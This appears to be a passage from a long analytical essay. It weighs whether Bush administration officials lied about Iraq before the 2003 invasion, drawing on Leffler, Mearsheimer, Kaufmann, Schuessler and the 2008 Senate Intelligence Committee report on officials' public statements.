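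Stieb cites an interview that fails such a check. Wolfowitz said in 2010 that he had not been worried about what Saddam would do in 2001, only about what Saddam might do by 2010 if containment collapsed. But in a memo written the week after September 11, Wolfowitz argued that even a 10 percent chance that Saddam was behind the attacks would make eliminating the threat a top priority. Stieb calls the later claim self-serving. It does seem to be wrong, but the memo that contradicts it also suggests that Wolfowitz was really alarmed in 2001.

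The historian Frank Costigliola suggested that the officials may have been spinning the story for themselves as well as for Leffler. They may also have felt excitement, ambition and a desire for revenge, then remembered only the fear after the war went badly. Costigliola notes that Leffler lists guilt and revenge among their motives, along with worry about what a second attack would do to the Republican Party. If Costigliola is right, the officials honestly told Leffler what they now believe about themselves, but their accounts are a poor guide to what they felt in 2002. It would not follow that they had secretly known Iraq did not have the weapons.

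In articles from 2004 and 2005, Leffler had used only the public record to argue that a sense of threat explained Bush's foreign policy. This means that his main argument does not depend on his later interviews, but also that he went into them expecting to hear about fear.

Duelfer, the reviewer who knew Iraq's weapons best, writes in *Confronting Saddam Hussein*, a review for The Cipher Brief, that Leffler's book matches what he saw at the time and corrects the slogan "Bush lied, people died". But he notes that Leffler repeats a common error, that Saddam threw the UN inspectors out in 1998. The inspectorate withdrew its own staff because the United States was about to bomb the sites they were monitoring.

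### Motives and goals

Leffler argues that Bush invaded Iraq because he felt threatened. Many critics think Bush wanted to make Iraq a democracy and used the weapons as a pretext, but Leffler separates a leader's motive for acting from what he hopes to achieve once he has decided to act. In his account, a free Iraq was something Bush hoped to achieve after deciding to invade. Rumsfeld felt the same threat but, Leffler says, "cared not a whit" about promoting freedom. When he and General Tommy Franks, who would command the invasion, began to plan it, they wrote down two aims, to change the regime and to remove the weapons.

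O'Connell thinks Bush had both motives. In August 2002 Bush signed a directive setting out eight goals for Iraq after Saddam, only one of which concerned weapons of mass destruction. Most of the others were about building a different kind of country, with elections, the rule of law and rights for women and minorities. Leffler replied that Bush's subordinates hardly carried out the directive. They assigned no significant money to rebuilding Iraq and could not agree on who would run it.

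That reply shows that the government was badly organized, but O'Connell was writing about what Bush wanted. A better answer is that any plan for governing a country after an invasion will be mostly about government, so counting the plan's goals does not show why a president would invade.

The political scientist James Lebovic doubts that anyone can separate motives and goals so sharply. He gives the example of someone who needs milk and would also like pudding. That person may truthfully say he is going to the store for milk, but unless he is certain he needs it, the pudding also affects whether he goes. Similarly, officials who hoped to transform Iraq might have accepted weaker evidence of weapons than they otherwise would have. This seems right, and it weakens Leffler's claim that democracy was not a motive. It does not make the officials liars, since people often ask too few questions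 about evidence that supports what they want to do.

Lebovic also asks why, if the fear of what Saddam might build in future mattered so much, officials blamed the CIA when the searches found nothing instead of citing that fear. He offers this as a criticism of Leffler, but it supports the case that officials were sincere, because it suggests they had been counting on the weapons being there. His question about why the administration did so little to secure the suspected weapons sites casts doubt on their sincerity. Jervis had attributed this to bad planning, and Leffler's account of a feuding and poorly managed government makes that explanation more plausible.

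### Threatening war to avoid it

Leffler's most disputed claim is that Bush threatened Iraq partly to avoid a war. Political scientists call this coercive diplomacy, and Bush "loved that terminology" when Rice taught it to him. From late summer 2002, he sent forces to the region while seeking a new UN resolution, hoping that Saddam would give up his weapons or flee.

This strategy is hard to tell apart from preparing for a war one has already chosen. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, called this a paradox, according to Schoenfeld's sympathetic review, *Was the Iraq War a Foreseeable Blunder?* (2023). Diplomacy could work only if Saddam was sure that force would follow its failure. Bush would have needed troop movements and war plans either way, so they are poor evidence of his intentions.

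Leffler relies instead on British sources. In April 2002, he writes, Bush agreed there would be no invasion if Saddam complied with UN resolutions. In August Bush took Blair and Powell's advice to go back to the UN. Blair said that if Saddam had let the inspectors in and complied, "action would have been avoided", and that he had made this clear to Bush, who agreed. This is some evidence against Jervis's charge, based on Feith's memoir, that the diplomacy was a charade. But Blair was speaking in hindsight, and he had as much reason as Bush to say the offer had been real.

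Megan Stewart, a political scientist, was not persuaded by Leffler's argument. She thinks most of the evidence in his own book suggests that Bush wanted Saddam gone and knew this would take a war. Bush said that all Saddam cared about was staying in power, so he can hardly have expected Saddam to leave. British officials doubted that a coup would work. The diplomacy had few downsides for Bush and gave him time to plan the invasion and find allies. Stewart notes that when the inspectors began to make progress in early 2003 and asked for more time, Bush refused.

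Stieb adds that the administration had defined success so that inspections were bound to fail. Rumsfeld and Cheney said the inspectors' job was to confirm that Iraq's leaders had had a change of heart, which both men thought impossible. Cheney told Blix, the chief inspector, that "we will not hesitate to discredit you" if his reports contradicted what Washington believed. The threat is strong evidence that Cheney did not want to give inspections a fair chance. It also suggests that he was sure Iraq had the weapons, because if he had suspected otherwise, he would have had more reason to fear what Blix might report than to threaten him so openly.

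Leffler replied that Bush, unlike some of his advisers, might have settled for less than Saddam's removal, "however grudgingly and reluctantly". Neither Bush nor Blair expected Saddam to comply, but the choice would have been Saddam's. An ultimatum can be honest even if the person giving it expects a refusal, as long as they would keep their word if the other side complied.

Even Leffler's account leaves it unclear whether Bush would have kept his promise of peace if Saddam disarmed. In a passage that Schoenfeld quotes at length, Leffler writes that Bush never worked out whether he wanted to remove Saddam or disarm him, and that at times he saw the demand for inspections "as a ruse to justify military invasion". This may be the most damaging sentence in a book that sets out to defend Bush's sincerity, because if he thought of inspections that way when he told the public that disarming would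 be enough, he was deceiving them. Bush also blurred the two goals himself in the late summer of 2002, when he said that there were many ways to change a regime and that Saddam might do it by disarming. If he saw disarmament as a form of regime change, he could promise peace in return for it and still tell his staff that he had not given up on regime change.

Saddam let the inspectors return, but he could never fully test the offer because, as Immerman points out, he had no weapons to surrender. Bush was certain that the weapons existed, so he took Saddam's truthful denial as defiance.

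### The date of the decision

The dispute over when Bush decided on war matters because the administration insisted from September 2002 that Saddam could still avoid an invasion. If Bush had already decided to invade whatever Saddam did, that was a lie. The date is much weaker evidence of whether Bush believed Iraq had the weapons, since a president who was sure of them might well have decided early.

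Paul O'Neill, Bush's first treasury secretary, said that from the start the administration was looking for a way to remove Saddam. In April 2001 a Pentagon aide sent Wolfowitz an eight-page plan called "A Strategy to Liberate Iraq", which proposed arming Iraqi exiles and supporting them with American air strikes. O'Connell thinks Leffler should have dealt with this evidence. Leffler replied that Bush never saw the plan, and that the memo his senior advisers did consider offered only options short of a full invasion, and they then put those options aside. Leffler does not deny that Bush wanted Saddam gone, but argues that it was not a priority before September 11.

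Leffler has a harder time explaining the summer of 2002. That July, Richard Haass, the State Department's head of policy planning, tried to discuss with Rice whether attacking Iraq was wise. By his account, she dismissed the question, saying that the president had made up his mind. Tenet also recalled that senior CIA officials sensed early on that war was inevitable. Lebovic concludes that Bush saw no need for further discussion because he had already decided.

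Both stories come from memoirs, which critics fault Leffler for relying on, although Haass's is more credible because it does not flatter the White House. Rice's remark is also ambiguous. She could have meant that Bush had decided to confront Saddam, which Leffler argues was not yet a decision to invade. Other insiders were unsure. Relations between Cheney's office and the State Department were so bad that Edelman had to meet a senior diplomat, Marc Grossman, discreetly in a Washington art gallery. Grossman asked whether the president had decided on war, and Edelman said he did not think so.

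Leffler dates the final decision to early 2003, when Bush concluded that his threats had failed. Stieb accepts that the decision to invade came in January 2003, but thinks that Bush and his advisers had settled on removing Saddam long before then and were arguing only about how to do it. He prefers the scholar Michael Mazarr's view that by early 2002 the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall, whatever that took.

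Leffler and Stieb therefore disagree less about when Bush decided to invade than about what was still undecided before then. If Stieb is right, Bush could truthfully say in the autumn of 2002 that he had not ordered an invasion, and still mislead people about whether disarmament would satisfy him. Even if Leffler's date is right, any claim after January 2003 that Bush was still undecided was untrue. Bush was more open about his aim in his address of 17 March, when he demanded that Saddam leave the country.

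There may never be a document that shows when the decision was made. The journalist Robert Draper interviewed more than 300 people for a book on the decision and found "no 'process' of any kind", according to a review carried by Bunk. Leffler similarly found that Bush never asked his advisers whether invading Iraq was a good idea. Most of the records are still classified. Wolfe-Hunnicutt noted that, as of January 2024, the State Department's official series of historical documents contained nothing on the invasion. The law requires the department to publish that material within 30 years, by 2033, but it rarely meets the deadline.

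## The view that leaders lied: Mearsheimer and others

Leffler thinks too many books about the war dwell on lying. The best-known scholarly one is *Why Leaders Lie* (2011), in which Mearsheimer accuses the Bush administration of telling four major lies before the invasion. The charges concern other things that officials said or implied, and he does not accuse anyone of inventing the weapons. For each charge, the speaker did not lie if he or she honestly held a certain belief, and that belief differs from one charge to the next.

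| The alleged lie | The belief that would clear the speaker |
| --- | --- |
| Officials knew with complete certainty that Iraq had WMD | That the evidence really was conclusive |
| They had foolproof evidence that Saddam was closely allied with Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda | That this evidence really was conclusive |
| Saddam was partly responsible for the September 11 attacks, which they implied without saying so | That he was partly responsible |
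| They were still open to a peaceful settlement | That Bush had not yet decided on war |

Believing that Iraq had weapons would not clear the leaders of any of these charges. Leffler could therefore be right that they were sincere about the weapons, and Mearsheimer could still be right that they lied.

Mearsheimer also rejects the excuse that Saddam caused the error by pretending to have weapons to deter Iran. Tenet and the Iraq Survey Group both gave this explanation, but Mearsheimer found no evidence for it in the public record. Saddam had said more than once that he had no such weapons. But in a lecture covered by The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, Mearsheimer wrongly said that Saddam had not lied in the 1990s either. Iraq falsely denied having a biological weapons program until 1995, which gave American officials an honest reason to disbelieve its denials in 2002, even though those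 were true.

### False certainty

Suppose an official thought there was a 90 percent chance that Iraq had chemical weapons. He could honestly say he believed Iraq had them. But if he said there was no doubt, he would be saying something he knew to be false, and that would be a lie even if soldiers later found the weapons.

Some readers misunderstand this charge. A reviewer for Mises Wire accepted the other three but hesitated over this one because he took the alleged lie to be the claim that Iraq had weapons. A commenter on *Ignoble Lies* (Farrell, 2004), a blog post about an early version of Mearsheimer's argument, made a similar mistake. He objected that a president who knew there were no weapons would also have known that an invasion would expose him. That is a good objection to the cruder accusation that Bush made the weapons up. But a president who expected to find weapons, and exaggerated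 only how sure he was, would have had little reason to fear exposure, because once soldiers found weapons, few people would have cared how thin the evidence had been.

A better objection is that people often feel certain on weak evidence. If Cheney felt no doubt, he was overconfident but honest when he said "there is no doubt."

Mearsheimer's definition supports two replies. First, it covers statements that the speaker only suspects are false, so an official who noticed a reason for doubt and spoke as if he hadn't would be lying. Second, many of the claims were about what the government knew, which an official can check, rather than about how sure the speaker felt.

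Mearsheimer says that he illustrates his arguments with historical examples and does not test them systematically, so much of the evidence has to come from others. The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann had already collected a good deal of it in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (*International Security*, 2004). He quotes Rumsfeld as saying of the weapons, ten days into the war, "we know where they are". Rumsfeld placed them around Tikrit and Baghdad "and east, west, south and north somewhat". He could have been confident that the weapons existed without knowing where they were, and the second half of his answer suggests that he didn't know.

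Bush's wording also changed quickly. On 12 September 2002 he told the UN that Iraq "likely" had stockpiles of chemical agents. Later that month, Kaufmann notes, he stated as fact that Iraq possessed biological and chemical weapons. At the time, a Defense Intelligence Agency report was circulating that said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was making or stockpiling chemical weapons. The October Estimate, which expressed high confidence, did not exist yet. Kaufmann does not show that Bush had read the agency's report, and the British dossier of 24 September may have made him more confident. Still, his use of "likely" at the UN shows that he or his speechwriters knew how to express some doubt about the claim.

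Cheney had less excuse in Nashville, where he admitted that the nuclear intelligence was uncertain. He clearly understood that such evidence can mislead, so it is harder to believe that he saw no room for doubt about the other weapons, though his admission doesn't prove that he saw any.

### September 11 and the uranium sentence

The charge about September 11 depends on Mearsheimer's rule that a misleading arrangement of true facts can be a lie. The charge mostly fails under a narrower definition that counts only false statements, because Bush never quite said that Saddam had helped the attackers.

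According to Kaufmann, Bush and others routinely mentioned the September 11 attacks and Saddam within a few words of each other. In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush asked Americans to imagine the 19 hijackers "with other weapons and other plans" and "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". Taken literally, "this time" implies that Saddam had not armed them before. But polls from August 2002 to March 2003 found that between 45 and 66 percent of Americans thought he had assisted the attackers, and Kaufmann thinks this way of speaking undoubtedly explains why so many believed it.

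He is probably too sure of that. The political scientist John Schuessler, who studied the same campaign, found that the public was ready to connect Iraq with the war on terror well before the administration encouraged it to. So what the public believed is poor evidence of what the administration wanted it to believe.

Bush lied by implication only if he meant people to conclude that Saddam Hussein was involved in the September 11 attacks and knew or suspected that this was false. There is fairly good evidence that he knew or suspected it was false. In September 2003 he said, "We've had no evidence that Saddam Hussein was involved with September the 11th." The charge is weaker against Wolfowitz, who seems to have believed for a time that Saddam was involved. Bush's intent is harder to establish. One badly worded sentence could be an accident of speechwriting, and only the repetition makes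 that unlikely. Officials could also see the public's mistake in the polls and could have corrected it, but failing to do so would be concealment, not lying, by Mearsheimer's own definitions.

The sentence about African uranium in the same address is a better test of the wider definition, because we have an account of how officials chose its words. Kaufmann, citing the *New York Times*, writes that Robert Joseph of Rice's staff asked a CIA expert, Alan Foley, to approve the claim. Foley said it was not credible. Joseph asked whether the speech could attribute the claim to British intelligence, and Foley answered that the CIA had told the British it doubted the story. Joseph finally got Foley to agree that the British had reported it, which was true.

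The sentence was honest on a narrow definition of lying, but on Mearsheimer's it was a lie if the person responsible knew or suspected that Iraq had not sought the uranium. The exchange shows that Joseph knew the CIA doubted the claim. It does not show that he doubted it too, since he may have trusted the British more. It also does not show whether anyone told Bush about the CIA's objection before he read the sentence out.

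### Withheld statements

Mearsheimer's example of concealment involves two captured al-Qaeda members, Abu Zubaydah and Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. Each told American interrogators that bin Laden had considered an alliance with Saddam and decided against it. The administration did not tell the public this before the war. Mearsheimer calls this deceptive but not a lie, because officials only kept silent.

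The example is weaker than it looks for Mohammed, because Kaufmann dates his capture to 1 March 2003, less than three weeks before the invasion. That left the administration little time to check his story or publish it. But Abu Zubaydah had been a prisoner since March 2002, seven months before Congress voted. Officials could reasonably have suspected Abu Zubaydah of lying to protect his organization. That would have justified treating his statement with caution, but not claiming "bulletproof" evidence of a link between Saddam and al-Qaeda, as Rumsfeld did in September 2002.

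The administration also kept quiet about part of the testimony of Hussein Kamil, the defector Cheney cited in Nashville. Kamil told UN interviewers in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the Gulf War. The transcript became public only when someone leaked it in February 2003.

Mearsheimer thinks people tolerate spin and concealment more than lying because spin and concealment are easier to defend against. People can ask for more information or listen to the other side. He admits that this defense fails when people don't know what to ask, and Kaufmann's evidence suggests that it failed badly here. Kaufmann counted forty caveats and dissents in the secret Estimate that the administration left out of what it published before the vote. The administration did not declassify the dissents until July 2003, so outsiders did not know there was a State Department dissent to ask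 about.

### The claim that war was avoidable

Bush cannot have been honestly mistaken about his own intentions, so this charge depends on when he decided on war. *‘The Moment Has Come to Get Rid of Saddam’* (Danner 2007) discusses a transcript of Bush's conversation with the Spanish prime minister, José María Aznar, on 22 February 2003, in which Bush said that American forces would be in Baghdad by the end of March. This is strong evidence because he was speaking privately to an ally, but it covers only the last month before the war, and even Leffler thinks Bush had made up his mind by then.

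The evidence for an earlier date is less direct. The British memo of July 2002 reported that Washington now saw war as inevitable. The journalist Michael Kinsley, in an exchange with Danner in *The New York Review of Books*, objected that the memo does not make clear whether the people who thought so were the ones deciding. *Decision Making, Intelligence, and the Iraq War* (Pfiffner 2008) describes a decision seemingly spread over a year or more. If Bush committed himself gradually, there may be no specific date on which saying he was undecided became a lie.

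### Lying for the national interest

Mearsheimer thinks Bush lied because he believed the country needed it, not for personal gain. He calls such lies strategic rather than selfish, and when they exaggerate a foreign threat to a leader's own people, he calls them fearmongering. Leaders who do this, he writes, "invariably believe that their assessment of the threat is correct", even when they lie about some of the details. Mearsheimer therefore agrees with Leffler that Bush was afraid of Iraq, but unlike Leffler, he thinks Bush lied to make the public equally afraid.

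Critics on the other side think this is too kind. A reviewer for the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, argued that the two kinds of lie overlap, because Bush's advisers also knew that looking tough on national security won elections. James Bovard complained in *Leviathan's Lies* (The American Conservative) that the book gives readers no way to tell which kind they are hearing. Both criticisms seem fair, but they concern the motive for lying, and a statement can be a lie whatever the motive.

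A scholar writing for Common Dreams (2019) went further and said the only evidence that the officials had been sincere about the weapons was their own words. But the memos from 2001 and 2002 that Leffler relied on are also evidence of sincerity, as is the surprise throughout the agencies when the searches found nothing.

In the 2004 paper that Farrell discusses, Mearsheimer argued that leaders who mislead the public often do so because their policy is bad, since a good policy would win an open debate. His favorite example counts against this. After a German submarine fired on the American destroyer *Greer* in 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt misrepresented the incident to help bring the United States into the war against Hitler. Mearsheimer thinks Roosevelt was right to lie. If so, a sound case can fail to persuade people, and Bush's exaggeration is not evidence that he knew his case was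 poor.

### Kaufmann on threat inflation

Kaufmann's own accusation is threat inflation, and he defines it so that nobody has to read the speaker's mind. He gives four signs, any one of which is enough:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims about many questions that have little to do with each other
- stricter standards for reassuring intelligence than for alarming intelligence
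- circular reasoning, such as inferring Iraq's weapons from Saddam's hostility and his hostility from the weapons

He finds all four in the administration's campaign. He concludes that top officials had already chosen their policy and picked intelligence for its political usefulness rather than its credibility. He quotes an unnamed official who came close to admitting spin, telling ABC News, "We were not lying," and that "it was just a matter of emphasis."

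The four signs alone are not enough to infer motives. Worst-case claims about biological weapons, aluminum tubes and terrorists would be suspicious if the questions were unrelated, but anyone convinced that Saddam was hiding weapons would have leaned the same way on all of them. Kaufmann also wrote before the Senate Intelligence Committee published its first report, and he underestimated how much of the error came from the agencies. For example, he says CIA analysts had concluded that the evidence on the tubes did not point to centrifuges, but the CIA was the main source of the centrifuge theory.

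Kaufmann is more persuasive on how the campaign worked. In what political scientists call the "marketplace of ideas," open debate in a democracy is supposed to expose bad arguments for war, and he wanted to know why it had not. Before 2002 the main question about Iraq was whether the United States could stop it from attacking its neighbors, and most experts thought it could. Officials replaced this with the question of whether Saddam might attack Americans, perhaps through terrorists. People who had been content to contain Iraq could now support a war without changing their minds about the old question. In polls in late 2002, between 70 and 90 percent of Americans thought Saddam would sooner or later attack the United States with WMD. Support for an invasion rose from about 50 percent in August 2002 to 66 percent in March 2003.

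Some of the officials had earlier said that Iraq could be deterred or contained. Rice wrote in 2000 that any Iraqi WMD would be "unusable because any attempt to use them will bring national obliteration". Powell said in February 2001 that he was confident of containing Iraq. Their change of view is not good evidence of insincerity, because September 11 came in between and a frightened official might honestly have stopped relying on deterrence. But Kaufmann is right that the administration never gave a serious argument for why deterrence would fail.

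The new question also shifted the burden of proof. Robin (2013), in *George W. Bush did not always lie about Iraq*, argues that officials often described a disaster that might happen, without lying or exaggerating, and skeptics then had to show that it wouldn't. No one can prove that a speaker lied about what a dictator might do, so any definition of lying will miss some of the most effective things Bush said.

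### Schuessler on deception

Schuessler's book *Deceit on the Road to War* (2015) makes a broader but milder accusation than Mearsheimer does. Schuessler counts as deception any deliberate attempt to mislead the public about what officials are thinking, whether by lying, spin or concealment. He found a great deal of spin and concealment before the Iraq war but "little outright lying".

Schuessler compares Bush with Roosevelt before the Second World War and Lyndon Johnson in Vietnam. He argues that a president who expects a costly war and strong opposition hides his intentions and looks for an incident that lets him blame the enemy. A president who expects an easy war and a willing public can be fairly open about wanting to fight, but exaggerates the danger to make the war look necessary. Schuessler calls this second strategy overselling and thinks Bush mainly used it.

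This fits awkwardly with Mearsheimer's charge that Bush pretended to be open to peace. In a debate about the book (McAllister, Caverley and colleagues, 2017, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 21*), Schuessler wrote that Bush was "much less coy" about his determination to remove Saddam than Roosevelt had been about fighting Germany. But he also described Bush's use of the UN as "setting a trap" for Saddam, which is much closer to Mearsheimer's charge.

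Schuessler relies mainly on other scholars' research, so his book doesn't independently confirm their findings. He allows that Bush and his advisers may have believed the faulty intelligence. He also cites Cheney's view that even a 1 percent chance of terrorists getting WMD had to be treated as a certainty. That view separates being certain from acting as if certain, which suggests why Cheney might have said "no doubt" when he had some doubt. The remark doesn't show how likely he thought it was that Iraq had weapons.

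The historian David Greenberg objected in the roundtable that lying violates democratic norms in a way that spin does not, and that Schuessler's definition of deception would also cover presidents promoting health care plans. Schuessler agreed that lying is worse but replied that looking only for lies misses subtler ways leaders mislead people. He has a point, but his definition covers so much that showing Bush deceived people in this sense tells us little about whether he lied.

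### What members of Congress said

Members of Congress from both parties also said that Iraq had the weapons, and 77 senators and 296 representatives voted to authorize war. According to Kaufmann, more than 130 members attended hearings on Iraq between July and October 2002, and none questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear program. If Democrats who had no wish to help Bush were as sure as he was, his certainty may have been an honest mistake.

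One answer is that they were repeating what the administration had told them, so their agreement is not independent evidence. This is only partly true, because Congress received the secret Estimate, with its dissents, before the vote. Another answer is that they feared looking weak. Kaufmann says many prominent Democrats, especially those hoping to run for president, preferred to criticize Bush for not being tough enough. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in *Security Studies*, likewise argues that a majority had opposed the war in early 2002 but fell silent. Greenberg points out that some did speak against the war, including Senators Ted Kennedy and Robert Byrd and many commentators.

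If some members of Congress spoke out of fear or ambition, their statements are weak evidence that anyone sincerely felt certain. The statements are better evidence that belief in the weapons was widespread, which Mearsheimer does not dispute. His definition of lying also applies to members of Congress. A senator of either party who had read the dissents on the nuclear program and then told voters there was no doubt about it was probably lying, but one who had read only the CIA's public paper could have said the same thing honestly.

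## How far public statements went beyond the intelligence: the Senate report of 2008

The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the administration's statements with the intelligence in the second phase of its inquiry, more systematically than Mearsheimer and Kaufmann, who collected examples one by one. It published the results on 5 June 2008 as *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*.

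### Checking the speeches

The committee chose the five speeches it thought had mattered most: Cheney's in Nashville, Bush's at the UN, in Cincinnati and to Congress in January 2003, and Powell's to the Security Council. It added other statements senior officials made between the summer of 2002 and March 2003. Staff sorted the claims into eight subjects: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons, WMD in general, delivery systems, links to terrorism, Saddam's intentions, and post-war Iraq. They then checked the claims against hundreds of finished intelligence documents (analysis written up for policymakers) from before 19 March 2003, according to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*.

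The committee described what searchers found after the invasion but did not use those findings to judge officials' statements. That is the right approach to a question about honesty, but it meant that a false claim could pass if the intelligence agencies had made the same mistake. The committee also left out what the UN inspectors had learned, so an official who ignored their findings could still be judged favorably. Crail notes that by mid-February 2003 Blix had told the Security Council that there was no evidence of stockpiles or active chemical or biological programs.

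The committee reached 16 conclusions. Two very different publications quote many of them: the Senate Democrats' *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal, 2008) and a magazine article by Behreandt (2008), *Did We Get Lied Into War?* These are the main findings:

| Claim | What the committee found |
| --- | --- |
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | The intelligence supported this |
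| Iraq had mobile germ laboratories | The intelligence supported this |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program | The intelligence generally supported this, but speakers left out substantial disagreements |
| Iraq was making chemical weapons (statements before the October 2002 Estimate) | Speakers left out the agencies' uncertainty |
| Iraq had underground WMD facilities that ordinary air strikes could not destroy | The intelligence did not support this |
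| Iraq had been in contact with al-Qaeda | The intelligence supported this, but speakers gave the impression that the contacts had led to cooperation |
| Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or Iraq had given al-Qaeda weapons training | The intelligence did not support this |
| Mohamed Atta, the leader of the September 11 hijackers, met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague | The agencies did not confirm this |
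| Saddam was prepared to give WMD to terrorists for attacks on the United States | The intelligence contradicted this |
| Iraq would be manageable after an invasion | Speakers left out the agencies' concerns and uncertainties |

### Weapons

The committee checked only whether officials' statements matched what the agencies had told them, so even the claims about mobile germ laboratories passed, although they came mostly from Curveball. On the central claim, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, Bush and Cheney were repeating their agencies' mistake.

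The report is more critical of the nuclear claims. On 8 September 2002 Cheney told a television interviewer that "we do know, with absolute certainty" that Saddam was buying equipment to enrich uranium for a bomb. The committee found that before the October Estimate some agencies believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, while others disagreed or doubted the evidence. Cheney's statement was therefore wrong about what the government knew, even if he felt certain himself. It is less clear that he knew this, because even Tenet says he learned only that month that the agencies disagreed about the aluminum tubes.

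Rumsfeld told the House Armed Services Committee in 2002 that "a good many" of Iraq's weapons facilities were "underground and deeply buried", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate committee, said many analysts had suspected that such facilities existed, but no agency was certain or claimed to know where they were. Wyden thought Rumsfeld wanted to show that bombing would not be enough and that the United States had to invade. That is plausible, but Rumsfeld may also have stated the analysts' suspicion as fact without noticing, as the analysts themselves had done with the trucks at the ammunition depots.

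### Al-Qaeda and the arming of terrorists

Officials departed further from the intelligence when they talked about terrorism. On the day the report was released, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse gave a speech, printed on the blog Emptywheel as *Whitehouse* (2008), in which he quoted the committee's finding that several CIA reports and a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2002 had "dismissed the claim that Iraq and al-Qa'ida were cooperating partners". Two months after that Estimate, Bush told Congress that Saddam "aids and protects terrorists, including members of al Qaeda". A week later, Powell described a "sinister nexus" between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

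The CIA may have caused some of the confusion. Its analysts wrote in a June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda that they had purposely interpreted the evidence aggressively, because they did not want to miss a threat after September 11. They returned to a more traditional approach in a paper that September. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticized this change in its 2004 report, saying readers would not necessarily understand the difference. An official who remembered the first paper might honestly have thought the link was stronger than the agencies did. But this is a poor excuse for speeches in January and February 2003, when officials had the more careful paper and an updated version of it.

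Cheney chose his words about the Prague meeting with some care. On 8 September he said he was not alleging that Iraq was responsible for September 11, but added that "we have reporting that places him [Mohamed Atta] in Prague" with a senior Iraqi intelligence official. Such a report existed, but according to the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in the Democratic Caucus's Senate Journal, the CIA investigated and concluded that there was no evidence of even one meeting. When Cheney's office offered the story to Powell for his UN speech, Powell refused to use it. His refusal shows that a senior official who checked the claim could find out how weak it was.

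Most people could not check what officials said against the intelligence, because the CIA's doubts were secret. The president and his officials could declassify intelligence whenever they liked, while anyone else who disclosed the rest of it risked prosecution. The 2008 report mentions this imbalance only briefly, but in *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, his speech presenting the report to the Senate, Rockefeller (2008) accused the administration of exploiting it. Selective declassification doesn't require a false statement, so it is cherry-picking or concealment. It also continued after the invasion. In a September 2006 speech printed in the Congressional Record (2006), a senator complained that information about the supposed Prague meeting was still secret. Members of both parties on the committee had found no justification for classifying it.

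The committee used the word "contradicted" in only one conclusion, about Saddam giving weapons to terrorists. In Cincinnati, Bush said it was "a hope against all evidence" to expect that Saddam would neither arm terrorists nor develop a nuclear weapon for blackmail. NNBW's *Bush Speech Overstated Iraq Report* notes that Bush omitted the Estimate's judgment that Saddam might arm terrorists only as a last resort, if he thought he could not stop an invasion.

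Bush could reasonably have disagreed with the agencies, which had little confidence in their own judgment about what Saddam would do when desperate. But in this sentence he was describing the evidence, and the best evidence his government had supported the opposite conclusion. If he had read that part of the Estimate or been told about it, the sentence is one of the hardest in the five speeches to defend as honest.

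These results count against the usual defense that officials trusted bad intelligence. Officials stayed close to the agencies' views on weapons, where the intelligence was alarming, but went beyond it on terrorism, where it was not. If they had simply trusted the intelligence, they should have stayed equally close to it on both subjects. They also played down intelligence that was discouraging about the war. The Defense Intelligence Agency had predicted that Iraqis would have an "ambivalent attitude toward liberation", but Cheney said three days before the invasion that they would greet Americans as liberators. He called this "my belief", and the committee acknowledged that officials had other sources of information about postwar Iraq.

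This pattern is good evidence that officials were arguing for a policy, but weaker evidence that they disbelieved what they said. An official convinced that Saddam was dangerous might have preferred the Pentagon policy office's view of Iraq's ties to al-Qaeda to the CIA's.

### "No judgment as to why"

The committee did not try to settle that question. Rockefeller told the Senate that its job was to decide whether the intelligence supported each statement, and that where it did not, the committee "renders no judgment as to why". *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims*, in the Los Angeles Times, had quoted a committee aide as saying it was "inherently problematic" to determine what policymakers were thinking and what they knew at the time.

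Rockefeller went beyond this limit when he spoke for himself. In the same speech he said that officials "had a message they were driving and they stopped at nothing to do that". He told reporters that the administration had led the country into war "under false pretenses". He may have been right, but these were his own opinions, and the ten senators who voted for the report were not endorsing them.

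Some journalists went further. Lobe (2008), in *Senate Finds Pre-War Bush Claims Exaggerated, False*, reported that the intelligence had generally not supported the claims about weapons, which is almost the opposite of what the committee found. A news story quoted on Steve Benen's blog wrongly said the committee had concluded that Bush and Cheney made statements "they knew at the time" were unsupported. Emptywheel's headline accused Bush of "lies". Whitehouse had not used that word, although he did say that Bush had misled the country and that several of Bush's claims were untrue.

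Whitehouse also misapplied one of the findings. He quoted the conclusion about chemical weapons production to show that Bush had exaggerated in Cincinnati. But that conclusion covers only statements made before the October 2002 Estimate, and Bush spoke six days after it came out. By then the agencies had told him that Iraq was making chemical weapons again.

The Senate Democrats' headline, that the administration "spun the truth", was closer to the findings. The Democrats presented the report as confirming a new memoir by Scott McClellan, Bush's former press secretary, who described the campaign for war as propaganda. McClellan wrote that the White House had shaded the truth, but he did not believe that Bush or his staff had "deliberately or consciously sought to deceive" the public. He had turned against the war and had little reason to protect them, though he may not have wanted to think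 he had worked for liars.

Supporters of the administration could cite the same report. In a *Washington Post* column that Prados quotes, Fred Hiatt called "Bush Lied" a "phony" story line that distracted from the larger failure, the faulty intelligence. Rockefeller had expected both sides to find something they liked in the report, and took this as a sign that its findings were fair.

### The Republican objections

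The committee had approved the report in April by ten votes to five. Two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, voted with the Democrats despite some misgivings. Four others, Christopher Bond, Saxby Chambliss, Orrin Hatch and Richard Burr, attached a minority view. Bond, the committee's vice chairman, called the report a waste of time, saying everyone already knew that officials had been wrong because of flawed intelligence. That explanation works well for chemical and biological weapons, but not for the alleged partnership with al-Qaeda, which the agencies had doubted.

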